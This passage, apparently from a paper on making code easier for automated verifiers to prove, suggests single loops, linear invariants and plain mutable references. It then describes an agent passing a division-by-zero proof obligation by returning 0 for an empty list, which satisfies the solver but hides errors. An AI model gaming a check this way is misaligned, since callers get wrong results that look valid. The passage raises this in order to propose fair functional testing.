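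The earlier sections do suggest what such an instruction could contain. For example, a nested loop that clears an array through the index m·i + j has a bounds obligation outside linear integer arithmetic. If the two loops together cover the whole array, a single loop does the same thing:

```
for k in range(len(a)):
    a[k] = 0
```

Almost any solver can find a loop invariant such as 0 ≤ k ≤ len(a). An agent could make other invariants easier to find by computing two related results in one loop instead of two, so that a linear invariant can relate them, or by passing values as arguments instead of changing global variables. In Rust, it could avoid RefCell where an ordinary mutable reference is enough.

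Some changes would make the proof easier but the program worse. For example, an agent can discharge the division-by-zero obligation in an averaging function by returning 0 for an empty list. The solver will accept this, but the caller may have needed an error, and a 0 that looks like a real average could be harder to notice than a crash. A fair test of solver-friendly code would therefore have to run the same functional tests on the original and solver-friendly versions, and count proved obligations only where the behaviour is still correct.
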